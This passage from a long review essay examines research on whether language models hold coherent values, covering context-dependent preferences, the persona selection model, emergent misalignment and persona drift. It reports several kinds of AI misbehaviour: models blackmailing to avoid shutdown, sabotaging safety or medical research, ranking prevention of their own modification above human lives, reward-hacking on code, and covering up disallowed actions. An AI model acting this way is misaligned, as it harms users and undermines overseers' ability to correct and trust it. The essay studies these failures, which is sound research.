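| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 69 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42.9 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 43 |
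| GLM-4.5 Air (chat) | 34.4 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 25 |
| GPT-5 chat | 19.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 19 |
| GLM-4.5 Air (base) | 7.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 7 |

Judging by the last column, refusals do not seem to explain much of the variation between models, although Gupta and colleagues attribute much of it to them. Single refusals lower a high score towards 50 while double refusals raise it, and for the Claude models the two effects nearly cancel. Another kind of evasion could matter more. In 15 per cent of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 replied to both prompts that it lacked the information. Even if the judge rated all of those pairs as complete agreement, the model's remaining pairs would average about 63.

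The judge is harsher than the scale implies. It gave a score of only 82 to pairs that Gupta and colleagues constructed to agree, and 8 to pairs that disagreed. The usable range is therefore 8 to 82, with the base version of GLM-4.5 Air at the bottom and the Claude models fairly near the top. Reasoning before answering raised the score of Qwen3 235B from 43 to 57, but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.5 Air.

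A model that takes the prompt as a request for a speech can score low without contradicting itself, just as a debating coach can write speeches for both teams. The base model's result is also what one would expect from text prediction, because the prompt reveals what the writer believes and the most probable continuation is an argument for that belief. But the prompts ask why "you" believe something, and a user who wants advice could reasonably take the response as the model's opinion. If a chatbot presents sweatshops as exploitation to one such user and as a stepping stone out of poverty to another, at least one of them has received bad advice.

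Even the base model didn't follow the prompts entirely. Another language model labelled the values in the base model's responses, and found accountability and equity more often than expected from the prompts alone, and evading accountability less often. The base model therefore leaned slightly toward the same values on both sides of the debates.

Models scored higher on widely known issues, while Moore and colleagues found that models are less consistent on controversial ones. Both findings may hold, because a widely known issue can be one that is no longer controversial. For example, school segregation in the nineteenth-century United States is in the best-known category, and few people now defend it.

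### The same choice in a different task

A chatbot is more likely to choose between values during another task, such as deciding which charity to praise in an article, than in answer to a direct question. People rarely ask one whether it would rather save a hundred dogs or receive a million dollars. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues) tests whether the task changes a model's choices. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) chose between pairs of options in five deployment contexts: while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and with no task at all. The models could reason within the task before choosing. Altogether they made more than 1.2 million choices.

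In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were objective. Five models, six traits and ten pairs of contexts gave 300 comparisons between contexts. The models' choices differed significantly in 111 of these (37 per cent), whereas chance alone would produce about 15. The choices differed significantly in 40 per cent of comparisons for subjective traits and 31 per cent for objective ones.

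Paraphrasing made a significant difference much less often than changing the task. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task did so in 22 of 60 comparisons, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. These counts don't measure how large the differences were. The gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" countries and poorer "Global South" ones moved by an average of 1.9 places on subjective traits and 0.4 on objective traits.

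The second experiment repeated the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes and fitted a separate set of utilities in each context. The broad order hardly changed. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and money above debt, so the average correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts was 0.96. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The table shows where the rankings changed most.

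| Outcomes | Average change of rank, out of 50 | Significant changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 3.1 | 34 |
| Human lives saved | 2.9 | 24 |
| The AI's own continuation | 2.7 | 22 |
| More power for AI | 2.7 | 19 |
| Money | 2.1 | 20 |
| World events | 1.4 | 7 |

A model's utilities can rank outcomes the same way in two contexts but imply different trade-offs. Suppose "no change" has a utility of zero and, in one context, averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 1.5. Averting the death is then worth two such payments, and this ratio is the exchange rate between the outcomes. If the utilities in a Reddit post are 3 and 0.6, averting the death is worth five payments. The ranking is the same, but the exchange rate is 2.5 times as high.

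Trhlik and colleagues calculated such rates for every pair of outcomes in all five contexts, then divided each pair's largest rate by its smallest. The median ratio was 2.47, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This ratio compares the two most extreme contexts, and the typical shift between two contexts was 1.55-fold. Five repetitions of one context would also give a ratio above 1, because each utility is an estimate. In addition, a rate becomes very unstable when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero. The rate between human lives and large sums of money is less affected by that problem, but it still varied 1.89-fold.

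These shifts are compatible with the stability that Mazeika and colleagues found when they surrounded the questions with long software logs. A task gives the model an audience and a style, while a log is irrelevant to the choice. When the models had no task, their reasoning was formal and unusually hedged, and only the Reddit rankings differed more from those in the other contexts. A test without a task therefore doesn't reveal a model's average preferences.

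The task may have a smaller effect when models aren't forced to choose between options. Trhlik and colleagues also had nine models write freely on 100 topics in the five contexts, and measured the emotions and personality traits in the texts. The models' ranking changed with the context, but the underlying differences were tiny.

### Did pretraining cause the shifts?

Trhlik and colleagues think that different contexts activate different judgments the models picked up in pretraining. Their main evidence is that the effects appeared in models from three countries and with different architectures. Some effects also went in the same direction across models. Compared with their average rankings, all five models ranked the Global South higher when writing a video script and the Global North higher when they had no task.

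This evidence doesn't show whether the shifts come from pretraining or post-training. The developers pretrained their models on much of the same public text, but they also use similar post-training methods, and all of them reward a model for giving users what they asked for. A model that learned in post-training to suit its audience would shift between a news article and a Reddit post, whoever built it. Comparing architectures doesn't separate the two explanations either, since every model went through both stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least, which might only mean that better models recognise genres better.

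Comparing each model before and after post-training would be more informative. Researchers could give a base model the opening of a news article or a video script, let it continue until it chose a country, and do the same with the finished assistant. If both models' choices shifted by the same amount in the same direction, pretraining would be the likely source. If only the assistant's choices shifted, the likely source would be post-training. If the base model's choices shifted more, pretraining would have created the effect and post-training would have reduced it.

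Trhlik and colleagues did not test base models, but other researchers have included them in comparisons that use other changes of context. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), for example, measures how often models go along with a contradictory belief expressed in the prompt.

| What changed | More consistent version |
|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation beforehand (Kovač and colleagues) | Post-trained, in every family with both versions |
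| Length of answer (Nair and Wang) | Post-trained, by a modest amount |
| Side of the issue (*VAL-Bench*) | Post-trained, 34 against 7 for GLM-4.5 Air |
| Belief expressed in the prompt (*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*) | Usually post-trained or no difference, but base for Qwen3 8B |
| Related questions on one topic (Moore and colleagues) | Base |

The last result may come from how Moore and colleagues measured consistency. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers. A base model that gave "yes" and "no" equal probability every time would count as perfectly consistent, even though it had no opinion. That would also explain why base models were about equally consistent on every topic, while post-trained models, like people, varied. Low scores for base models can be misleading too, because these models often fail to follow test instructions.

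On balance, models seem to depend heavily on context before post-training, which usually reduces this dependence. This fits the mathematics of prediction and makes the explanation from pretraining plausible. But it doesn't show that the shifts in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* already existed in the base models, since post-training could have added some.

### Which shifts are reasonable?

A model's expressed values are most clearly incoherent when they shift with a change of context that is irrelevant to the question. For example, a chat about chess is no reason to care less about tradition, and translating a dilemma doesn't change who gets hurt.

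A model that names one country as having better vibes in a video script and another in a school essay hasn't made a mistake, because there is no correct answer and a human ghostwriter would also choose differently for the two audiences. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its estimate of what the user expects. One way to separate them would be to ask experienced journalists and video bloggers to make the same choices. Fitting the genre would be a good explanation if the models' shifts matched the differences between the writers, but not if they went in other directions.

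A change of genre doesn't justify a change of answer when the question has a correct one. Life expectancy is the same in a news article and a Reddit post, so the significant shifts on objective traits mean the model is wrong in at least one of the contexts. Genre also doesn't justify a change in how a model weighs human lives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ranked preventing an AI from being modified above preventing a person's death when it had no task or was writing news articles or Reddit posts. In school essays, it ranked preventing the modification higher for deaths in six of seven world regions, and in video scripts for deaths in two.

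The results support part of premise 3. Models express different values in different contexts, and the differences are systematic. But most of the ranking stays the same across contexts, with the average outcome moving only 2.5 places out of 50. If the values expressed in each context are fragments, they overlap a great deal, as Lewis thought his own beliefs did. A ghostwriter with one set of values would produce much the same pattern, at least for the countries.

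For people who rely on a model, whether they can predict a shift in its expressed values may matter more than whether the shift comes from fragmented values or from writing in someone else's voice. An editor who knows that a model favours poorer countries in video scripts can allow for that. A preference about human deaths that appears in school essays but not in news articles is harder to allow for, because an editor would be unlikely to look for it there.

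## Does post-training settle on one character?

Post-trained models usually give more consistent answers than base models when the context changes. Premise 5 of the sceptical argument, that post-training leaves a model's incompatible values as they were, should therefore be re-examined. The most detailed account of how post-training affects the many voices in a corpus is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026. On this account, post-training gives the Assistant a character of its own but leaves the other characters in the model.

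### From many characters to one

Suppose a story begins with Linda asking her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue it well, a base model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate a wide range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. A base model can even serve as a crude assistant if the prompt is a dialogue that ends where the Assistant's reply should come. At that point, the Assistant could still have many different characters, such as helpful, rude or manipulative ones.

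Post-training changes the probabilities of these hypotheses. Each training example pairs a prompt with a reply, making characters who would give that reply more probable and others less probable. One can predict what an example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that reply. Marks and colleagues credit this idea to Andreas, Evan Hubinger, Murray Shanahan, Steven Byrnes and the writers known as janus and nostalgebraist, among others.

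Under the persona selection model, post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, and a prompt can shift it further, so the Assistant can differ between contexts. For example, if a prompt contains a long series of dialogues in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests, the model may agree to the next one, because the dialogues are strong evidence of a character who agrees to everything.

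### When examples agree and when they don't

The arithmetic is the same as for guessing who wrote a passage. Suppose that before post-training, the Assistant has a 0.7 probability of being a strict moralist and a 0.3 probability of being a gentler character. As before, the strict moralist calls the comforting falsehood wrong 90 per cent of the time, and the gentler character does so 10 per cent of the time. Each training example in which the Assistant calls it wrong multiplies the odds of the strict moralist by nine. After three examples, that character's probability is above 99.9 per cent. If strict moralists in the corpus also condemn flattery, the Assistant will tend to condemn it too, even though no training example mentioned flattery. A little training could produce coherent values in this way.

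The examples may also point to different characters. Suppose four of eight examples recommend telling the patient the truth and the other four recommend the falsehood. Suppose also that a few writers in the corpus recommend whichever the patient would want. This third character starts with a probability of 1 per cent and follows its rule 90 per cent of the time. The table gives the probability of each character, in per cent.

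| Character | Before training | After eight examples that match the patients' wishes | After eight examples with no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69 | 1.0 | 69 |
| Gentle | 30 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Follows the patient's wishes | 1 | 98.5 | 1 |

In the first case the examples look contradictory, but a rare character explains all of them and quickly becomes the most probable. Post-training then reconciles the examples, but only because some authors had already worked out how. In the second case, perhaps because the people who wrote the examples disagreed, each character fits half of them, so training does not settle on any character. Worse, someone who answers by tossing a coin is about 60 times as likely to produce those eight answers as any of the three characters. If the corpus contains such people, inconsistent examples will favour an inconsistent Assistant.

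Marks and colleagues describe a small case that may have this cause. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, but began its reply by calling the sum incorrect, then reversed itself. They suspect that the model represents the Assistant both as someone who answers "no" to suspiciously easy questions and as someone who knows arithmetic.

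These calculations treat post-training as pure Bayesian updating. Marks and colleagues find that view somewhat too strong, because post-training also teaches things that no character in the corpus knew, such as the syntax a model needs to use software tools.

### Small lessons with broad effects

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world when asked about other things. The training data mentioned neither. But someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the examples raise the probability of a malicious Assistant. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were still the nineteenth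 century and gave the number of American states as 38.

If training examples work by implying something about a character, the same reply should have a different effect when the prompt gives an innocent reason for it. When researchers changed the prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code, the broad misbehaviour disappeared. Similarly, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that training Claude to cheat on programming tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but not when the prompts had asked it to cheat. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

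This evidence is striking, but the persona selection model is easier to apply once the results are known than in advance. Insecure code could indicate malice, sarcasm or incompetence, and the persona selection model doesn't specify which a given language model will infer. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) also cites a rival explanation by Soligo and colleagues that doesn't involve characters. They propose that training finds a general change towards bad behaviour more easily than a change confined to code. Both explanations could be right if the general change is easy to find because pretraining had already grouped bad traits together, but the success of one isn't independent support for the other.

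Giving an innocent reason for the bad behaviour may also remove less misalignment than it seems to. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Dubiński and colleagues found that requesting the bad behaviour during training hides the misalignment from general tests but leaves it intact on prompts that resemble the training data. Mixing good examples in with the bad ones, or adding harmless training afterwards, had the same result. In terms of characters, the malicious one is no longer the default, but prompts like the training data still bring it out.

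### Parts that the Assistant shares with other characters

Researchers have also looked for the Assistant's traits inside networks by breaking a model's internal activity down into "features", each of which tends to become active with a particular concept. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet becomes active when the model faces an ethical dilemma or reads a story about a character who faces one. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a feature that became more active after training had produced emergent misalignment. The misbehaviour got worse when they amplified the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so the training seems to have drawn on a kind of character the model had already learned.

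Features learned during pretraining mostly keep their meaning after post-training. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotional content can be detected as accurately from the internal activity of base models as from that of their post-trained versions, although post-training rearranges how the networks represent it.

In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model, and such features often concern refusals or the format of dialogues. But they acknowledge that current methods may be better at finding features that come from pretraining than at finding new ones. Sharing features with other characters also doesn't show that the Assistant shares their values. An actor uses the same memory and voice to play Hamlet as he does in his own life, and he need not have Hamlet's values.

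### Training a model to state what it takes to be false

If post-training works by suggesting a character, training a model to assert things it represents as false should suggest a liar, even when the falsehoods are harmless. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, and sorted them into five levels, from slightly wrong to nonsensical. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on each level and asked each copy unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment.

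After training on mathematics, 4 per cent of the answers were misaligned with the mildest errors and over 60 per cent with the worst. The model's general abilities hardly changed. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had given the wrong answers a lower probability. The trained copies wrote the false answers to open-ended questions, but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

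This first experiment doesn't separate disbelief from absurdity. The answers the model disbelieved most were also the strangest, and nonsense might disturb a model for other reasons. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the model was confident about, mostly from recent news, and reversed each in two ways. One set of training texts came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other set described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. The training data did not include the instructions.

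The coherent story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the instructed version, misalignment rose with how strongly the network still represented the original fact as true. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions, excluding a fact about Pluto that didn't fit the pattern. The persona selection model explains the difference well, because a character who asserts a falsehood is lying only if they know it is false.

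Disbelief may not be the only cause. The two kinds of text also differed enough in wording for a simple word-counting program to tell them apart, and something in the style of the instructed texts could have contributed. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the two datasets activated the model's representations of dishonesty and manipulativeness about equally. If the instructed texts depict a liar and the stories don't, we would expect those activations to differ.

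In the experiment, the effect of a contradiction about cooking spread beyond cooking, towards the things a dishonest character might say. This differs from classical logic, where a contradiction implies every statement. The experiment also shows that post-training can add an inconsistency that pretraining didn't create. None of the 12 facts was a moral claim, but a similar risk may arise when developers train a model to profess a value that the rest of its behaviour contradicts. Marks and colleagues give a milder example. If a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential, training it to say that it can't disclose them is better than training it to deny having any, because a liar would deny having them.

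### Is there anything behind the character?

Even if the Assistant had perfectly coherent values, they would not determine the system's behavior if something else in the network had its own aims. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this and are unsure which is right.

On one extreme view, the network is a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation. The simulated Assistant can have goals, but the network running it has none.

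Two arguments favour the operating system view. The first is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has, which would leave little room for a new agent to develop. The second is that once a network can simulate people who pursue goals, adapting one of them is easier than building another source of goals from nothing. The main argument against the view is that networks can learn goal-directed behaviour without any human text. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, by trying moves and receiving rewards. The first argument may weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning in post-training.

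A coin-toss experiment counts against the extreme form of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user said they would toss a coin, then set a probability problem if it came up heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers. The base model gave both results about equal probability.

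A pure simulator with a well-behaved character inside it should have stayed near 50 per cent, because a coin has no preferences and neither the coin nor the user is the Assistant. Three explanations are possible, and in each of them post-training affected more than one character. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences for itself, post-training may have made the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, or the model may now predict that stories will turn out as the Assistant would like.

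An intermediate view is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch personalities whenever the user seems bored. No single personality would aim to keep users engaged, but the system as a whole would. Similarly, if users reward agreement, a model giving moral advice could be strict with strict doctors and gentle with gentle ones. Each character would have coherent values, but the switching would serve a value that none of them holds. Asking only about honesty and kindness wouldn't reveal that value, so a researcher would also have to vary what the user wants to hear.

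### Teaching a character on purpose

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that AI models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe trying to remove such behaviour from older Claude models. They considered whether earlier training had accidentally rewarded it, but concluded that it arose mainly because the safety training didn't cover similar situations. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the tests the model read email and operated software by itself. Without relevant training, the model seems to have treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as the AI in such a story might.

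One result fits this explanation particularly well. In a test where it could sabotage medical research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. A different name is no reason to care less about sabotage. Apparently the better-behaved character was attached to the name Claude, and other characters were available under other names.

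Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI behaved well. Then they tried examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
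|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| Similar to the tests, good behaviour | 30 | 15 |
| Similar to the tests, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 | 3 |
| The same, larger set | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Training on advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the tests, even though the user faced the dilemma in the advice, not the model. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, while training on cases like the tests hardly improved results on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

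The advice had to be good to make much difference. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time, hardly less than with no advice.

Training on documents also worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic texts about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably, and then on ordinary conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. This agrees with an earlier finding by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered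 in German without having seen an example.

The training did not fully attach the model to this character. When Kutasov and colleagues asked open-ended questions about values, the answers to "what does Claude think" differed from the answers to "what do you think". The gap remained when they added good examples of the AI discussing its own values, and it was also present in Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that, for a model, knowing what the Assistant values and answering as the Assistant are partly separate.

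### Why good behaviour may spread less than bad

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) is less hopeful. Lindsey, one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

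The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious approach, training on good behaviour in cases like the test, barely carried over. After many attempts, they arrived at a selection of methods that did carry over, but they tried these mainly on small and medium-sized models. They warn that their tests cover a limited set of failures. Lindsey's assessment is a general judgment, made when Anthropic was using more capable models for more kinds of work.

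A few thousand pieces of bad code can corrupt a whole character, while good examples have much more local effects. This may be because bad behavior is stronger evidence of character than good behavior. Suppose a malicious programmer sabotages 30 per cent of the programs he writes for others, and an honest one produces something equally dangerous 0.1 per cent of the time. A dangerous program then multiplies the odds that its author is malicious by 300, while a safe one multiplies the odds that he is honest by only about 1.4, since malicious programmers mostly write safe programs too. It takes about 16 safe programs to cancel the evidence from a single dangerous one.

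The same reasoning may explain why examples with ethical reasoning worked better than examples of good behaviour alone. An honest assistant would refuse to blackmail an engineer, but so would a timid one, or one that suspected a test. A refusal that explains why blackmail is wrong fits fewer of these characters. But the asymmetry doesn't always hold, since good examples had the larger effect in Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

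### Reconciling the sources or choosing among them

Premise 5 combines two claims. The evidence mostly supports the first, that the conflicting sources remain in the model after post-training. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. Other names, archaic names for birds, and prompts that resemble old training data bring out other characters. Deployment context also affects the choices of finished assistants, which is consistent with this claim.

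The other claim, that post-training changes nothing important, is much harder to defend. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing each source in the context where it appears. Post-training can reward one answer to the question about the dying patient and penalise the rest, so it can favour an author who has weighed honesty against kindness over authors who considered only one of them. Each piece of ethical advice that Kutasov and colleagues used, for example, weighs a user's reasonable goal against the norms they would have to break to reach it. The model's default character can then have more coherent values than the corpus they came from.

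A sceptic may answer that such an Assistant is only one more fragment, larger than the others and active more often. That is a fair description of a model that behaves differently depending on whether the prompt calls it Claude. But it would be a mistake to demand that post-training reconcile all the sources. If every character weighed honesty against kindness in the same way, the model couldn't write a convincing strict nun or kindly liar, and its advice would be no better. Users need the model to choose a character based on what they ask for. A doctor who requests a scene with a strict nun should get a strict nun, but a doctor who asks for advice should get the same considered view whether the prompt reads like a lecture or a leaflet, and whatever name it gives the AI.

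Researchers could test this by training a model on advice to doctors that weighs the two values. They could then ask it about the vet and the teacher under several names, both in conversation and while it operates software, and have it write the nun. If post-training has only attached a view to one name and one format, the model's advice will change when either one changes. If it has rewritten all the sources, the nun will start to compromise. Ideally, the advice would stay the same across names and formats, and the nun would still refuse to compromise.

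## Does the character last through long conversations?

A chatbot can keep its character in a short test and lose it later. People talk to chatbots for hours, and a programming agent may take thousands of steps on one task. Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from its default or assigned character during a long conversation.

Drift can affect a model's style, its claimed identity or its values. Suppose a model begins a conversation by advising a doctor, in plain prose, to tell a patient the truth. If it gives the same advice in mystical verse an hour later, only its style has changed. If it starts to claim that it is a spirit, its claimed identity has changed. If it now advises the doctor to tell the patient a comforting lie, its values may have changed.

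A model can keep describing its character correctly while playing it less strongly. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with strong, moderate or weak ADHD symptoms in an 18-turn conversation with a neutral partner. The models filled in a symptom questionnaire about themselves at three points, and other models rated their side of the conversation on a matching form. For characters with strong symptoms, self-ratings rose by 0.2 points on a 36-point scale between turns 6 and 18, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5. A questionnaire about values could miss a change in behaviour in the same way.

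### How far a model is from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift inside the network in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over the answers in which it actually played the part. They did the same for answers in its normal character. The Assistant Axis is the average for the normal character minus the average for all the roles. A new reply's position on this axis shows how close the model is to its normal character.

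The axis seems to reflect something the models learned early. The roles varied most along a direction close to this axis, with consultants and reviewers at the Assistant's end and bards and ghosts at the other. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the Assistant's end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training builds the Assistant from characters in the corpus.

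Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away when the user described emotional problems or discussed whether AI systems are self-aware. All three models did this, whichever of three other models played the user. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

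A model that has moved away from the Assistant character can return to it within the same conversation. In one example, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it answered unethical questions freely. A run of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the Assistant's range. When the user then asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of its responses.

Distance from the Assistant is only a rough guide to bad behaviour. The further a role took a model from the Assistant, the more often the model answered a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and models gave more harmful answers as the demon. Position on the axis can therefore show that a model has left its usual character, but not what the new character values.

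To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used "activation capping", which changes the internal activity h at certain layers by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is a minimum. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 2, the rule adds 3 units in the Assistant's direction. If the position is 7, it changes nothing. With τ set near the Assistant's typical position, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

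Those harmful answers came from prompts that assigned a dangerous character at the start. The evidence on gradual drift comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, Qwen without capping told a user whose family was worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with capping it gave cautious answers. The four tests also don't show whether a capped model can still write a convincing villain.

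### A coding session of 9,643 steps

Fifteen turns is a short session for a programming agent. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a real coding session in which the user wrote 1,242 messages and the agent took 9,643 steps. They copied the session at 12 points so that they could ask each copy unrelated questions without affecting the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored how Assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3, and they subtracted the score after the real session from the score after the filler.

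The session lowered the score by at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models tested, which came from 10 organisations. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.1's hardly changed, so the developer alone doesn't predict the effect. Training in step-by-step reasoning doesn't predict it either. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5's score fell by 1.20 and GPT-6's hardly fell.

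Programming tools summarise a session when it becomes too long for the model to read in full. Summarising removes most of the text, but it didn't reliably restore the usual character. Across 169 summaries in 57 sessions, the average gap changed by only 0.03 points.

The shift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and then shrank a little, so "drift" is a slightly misleading word for it. Shuffled text from a real session, or a session about a different project, had a similar effect. The models seem to have responded more to the kind of text in their context than to a long shared history.

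The size of the shift is also uncertain. The main judge's scores gave an average gap of 0.165 over the 57 sessions, but scores from five judge models differed even on the direction of the gap. Those scores were more consistent about which models shifted more. In the main session, a count of features such as hedging phrases, which doesn't depend on a judge, showed the same broad change.

The changes were mostly in style and willingness to express a preference. Answers to direct questions about identity hardly changed. When asked for a favourite programming language, one model disclaimed any preference after the filler but chose Python after the session. That difference isn't a reversal of values, and the model might also have chosen Python after the filler if forced to choose.

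### Does the opening instruction fade?

Researchers have proposed three main causes of drift. The oldest proposal is that the instruction at the start of a conversation has less effect as the conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other under different instructions, such as to reply in French or to be very happy. Within eight rounds, they followed their instructions noticeably less.

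A transformer divides a fixed amount of attention among all the earlier text. In a smaller Llama 2 model, Li and colleagues found that the opening instruction's share dropped with each new turn. To test whether this causes drift, they increased that share. For the same loss of general performance, the models followed their instructions better with this change than with two other remedies. This is good evidence that fading attention contributes to drift. But each copy of the model also began to follow its partner's instruction, which fading attention alone doesn't explain.

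If an instruction fades, repeating it should help. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, using four models to play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Judges rated the students' symptoms from 0 to 54. The last column of the table shows how much the decline slowed once the prompts could take effect.

| Prompt inserted | First rating | Last rating | Slower decline (%) |
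|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22 |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27 |
| Full description, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35 |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38 |
| Correction of specific behaviour, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87 |

No prompt stopped the decline, and prompting only after signs of drift worked no better overall than prompting on a fixed schedule. The specific corrections did much better, but the model that wrote them saw the ratings on the same items the judges used to measure success, so part of the gain may come from tailoring the corrections to those items.

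Some of the decline may also come from changes of subject. In a related experiment, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared free conversations with scripted ones of the same length. Scripted questions that kept returning to lessons, group work and homework removed up to 97 per cent of the decline, so length alone isn't the cause. But these questions also give the simulated student more chances to mention poor concentration than a chat about lunch does.

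Instructions about values fade too. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that when the first message told two models to express very high or very low benevolence, the effect weakened in both directions over 100 turns. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) provide a way to distinguish fading from agreement with the user. They trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity which values a text expresses, and applied it to conversations of ten turns. By default, the models favoured universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) over power, and self-direction over security. The researchers then pushed them towards power and security.

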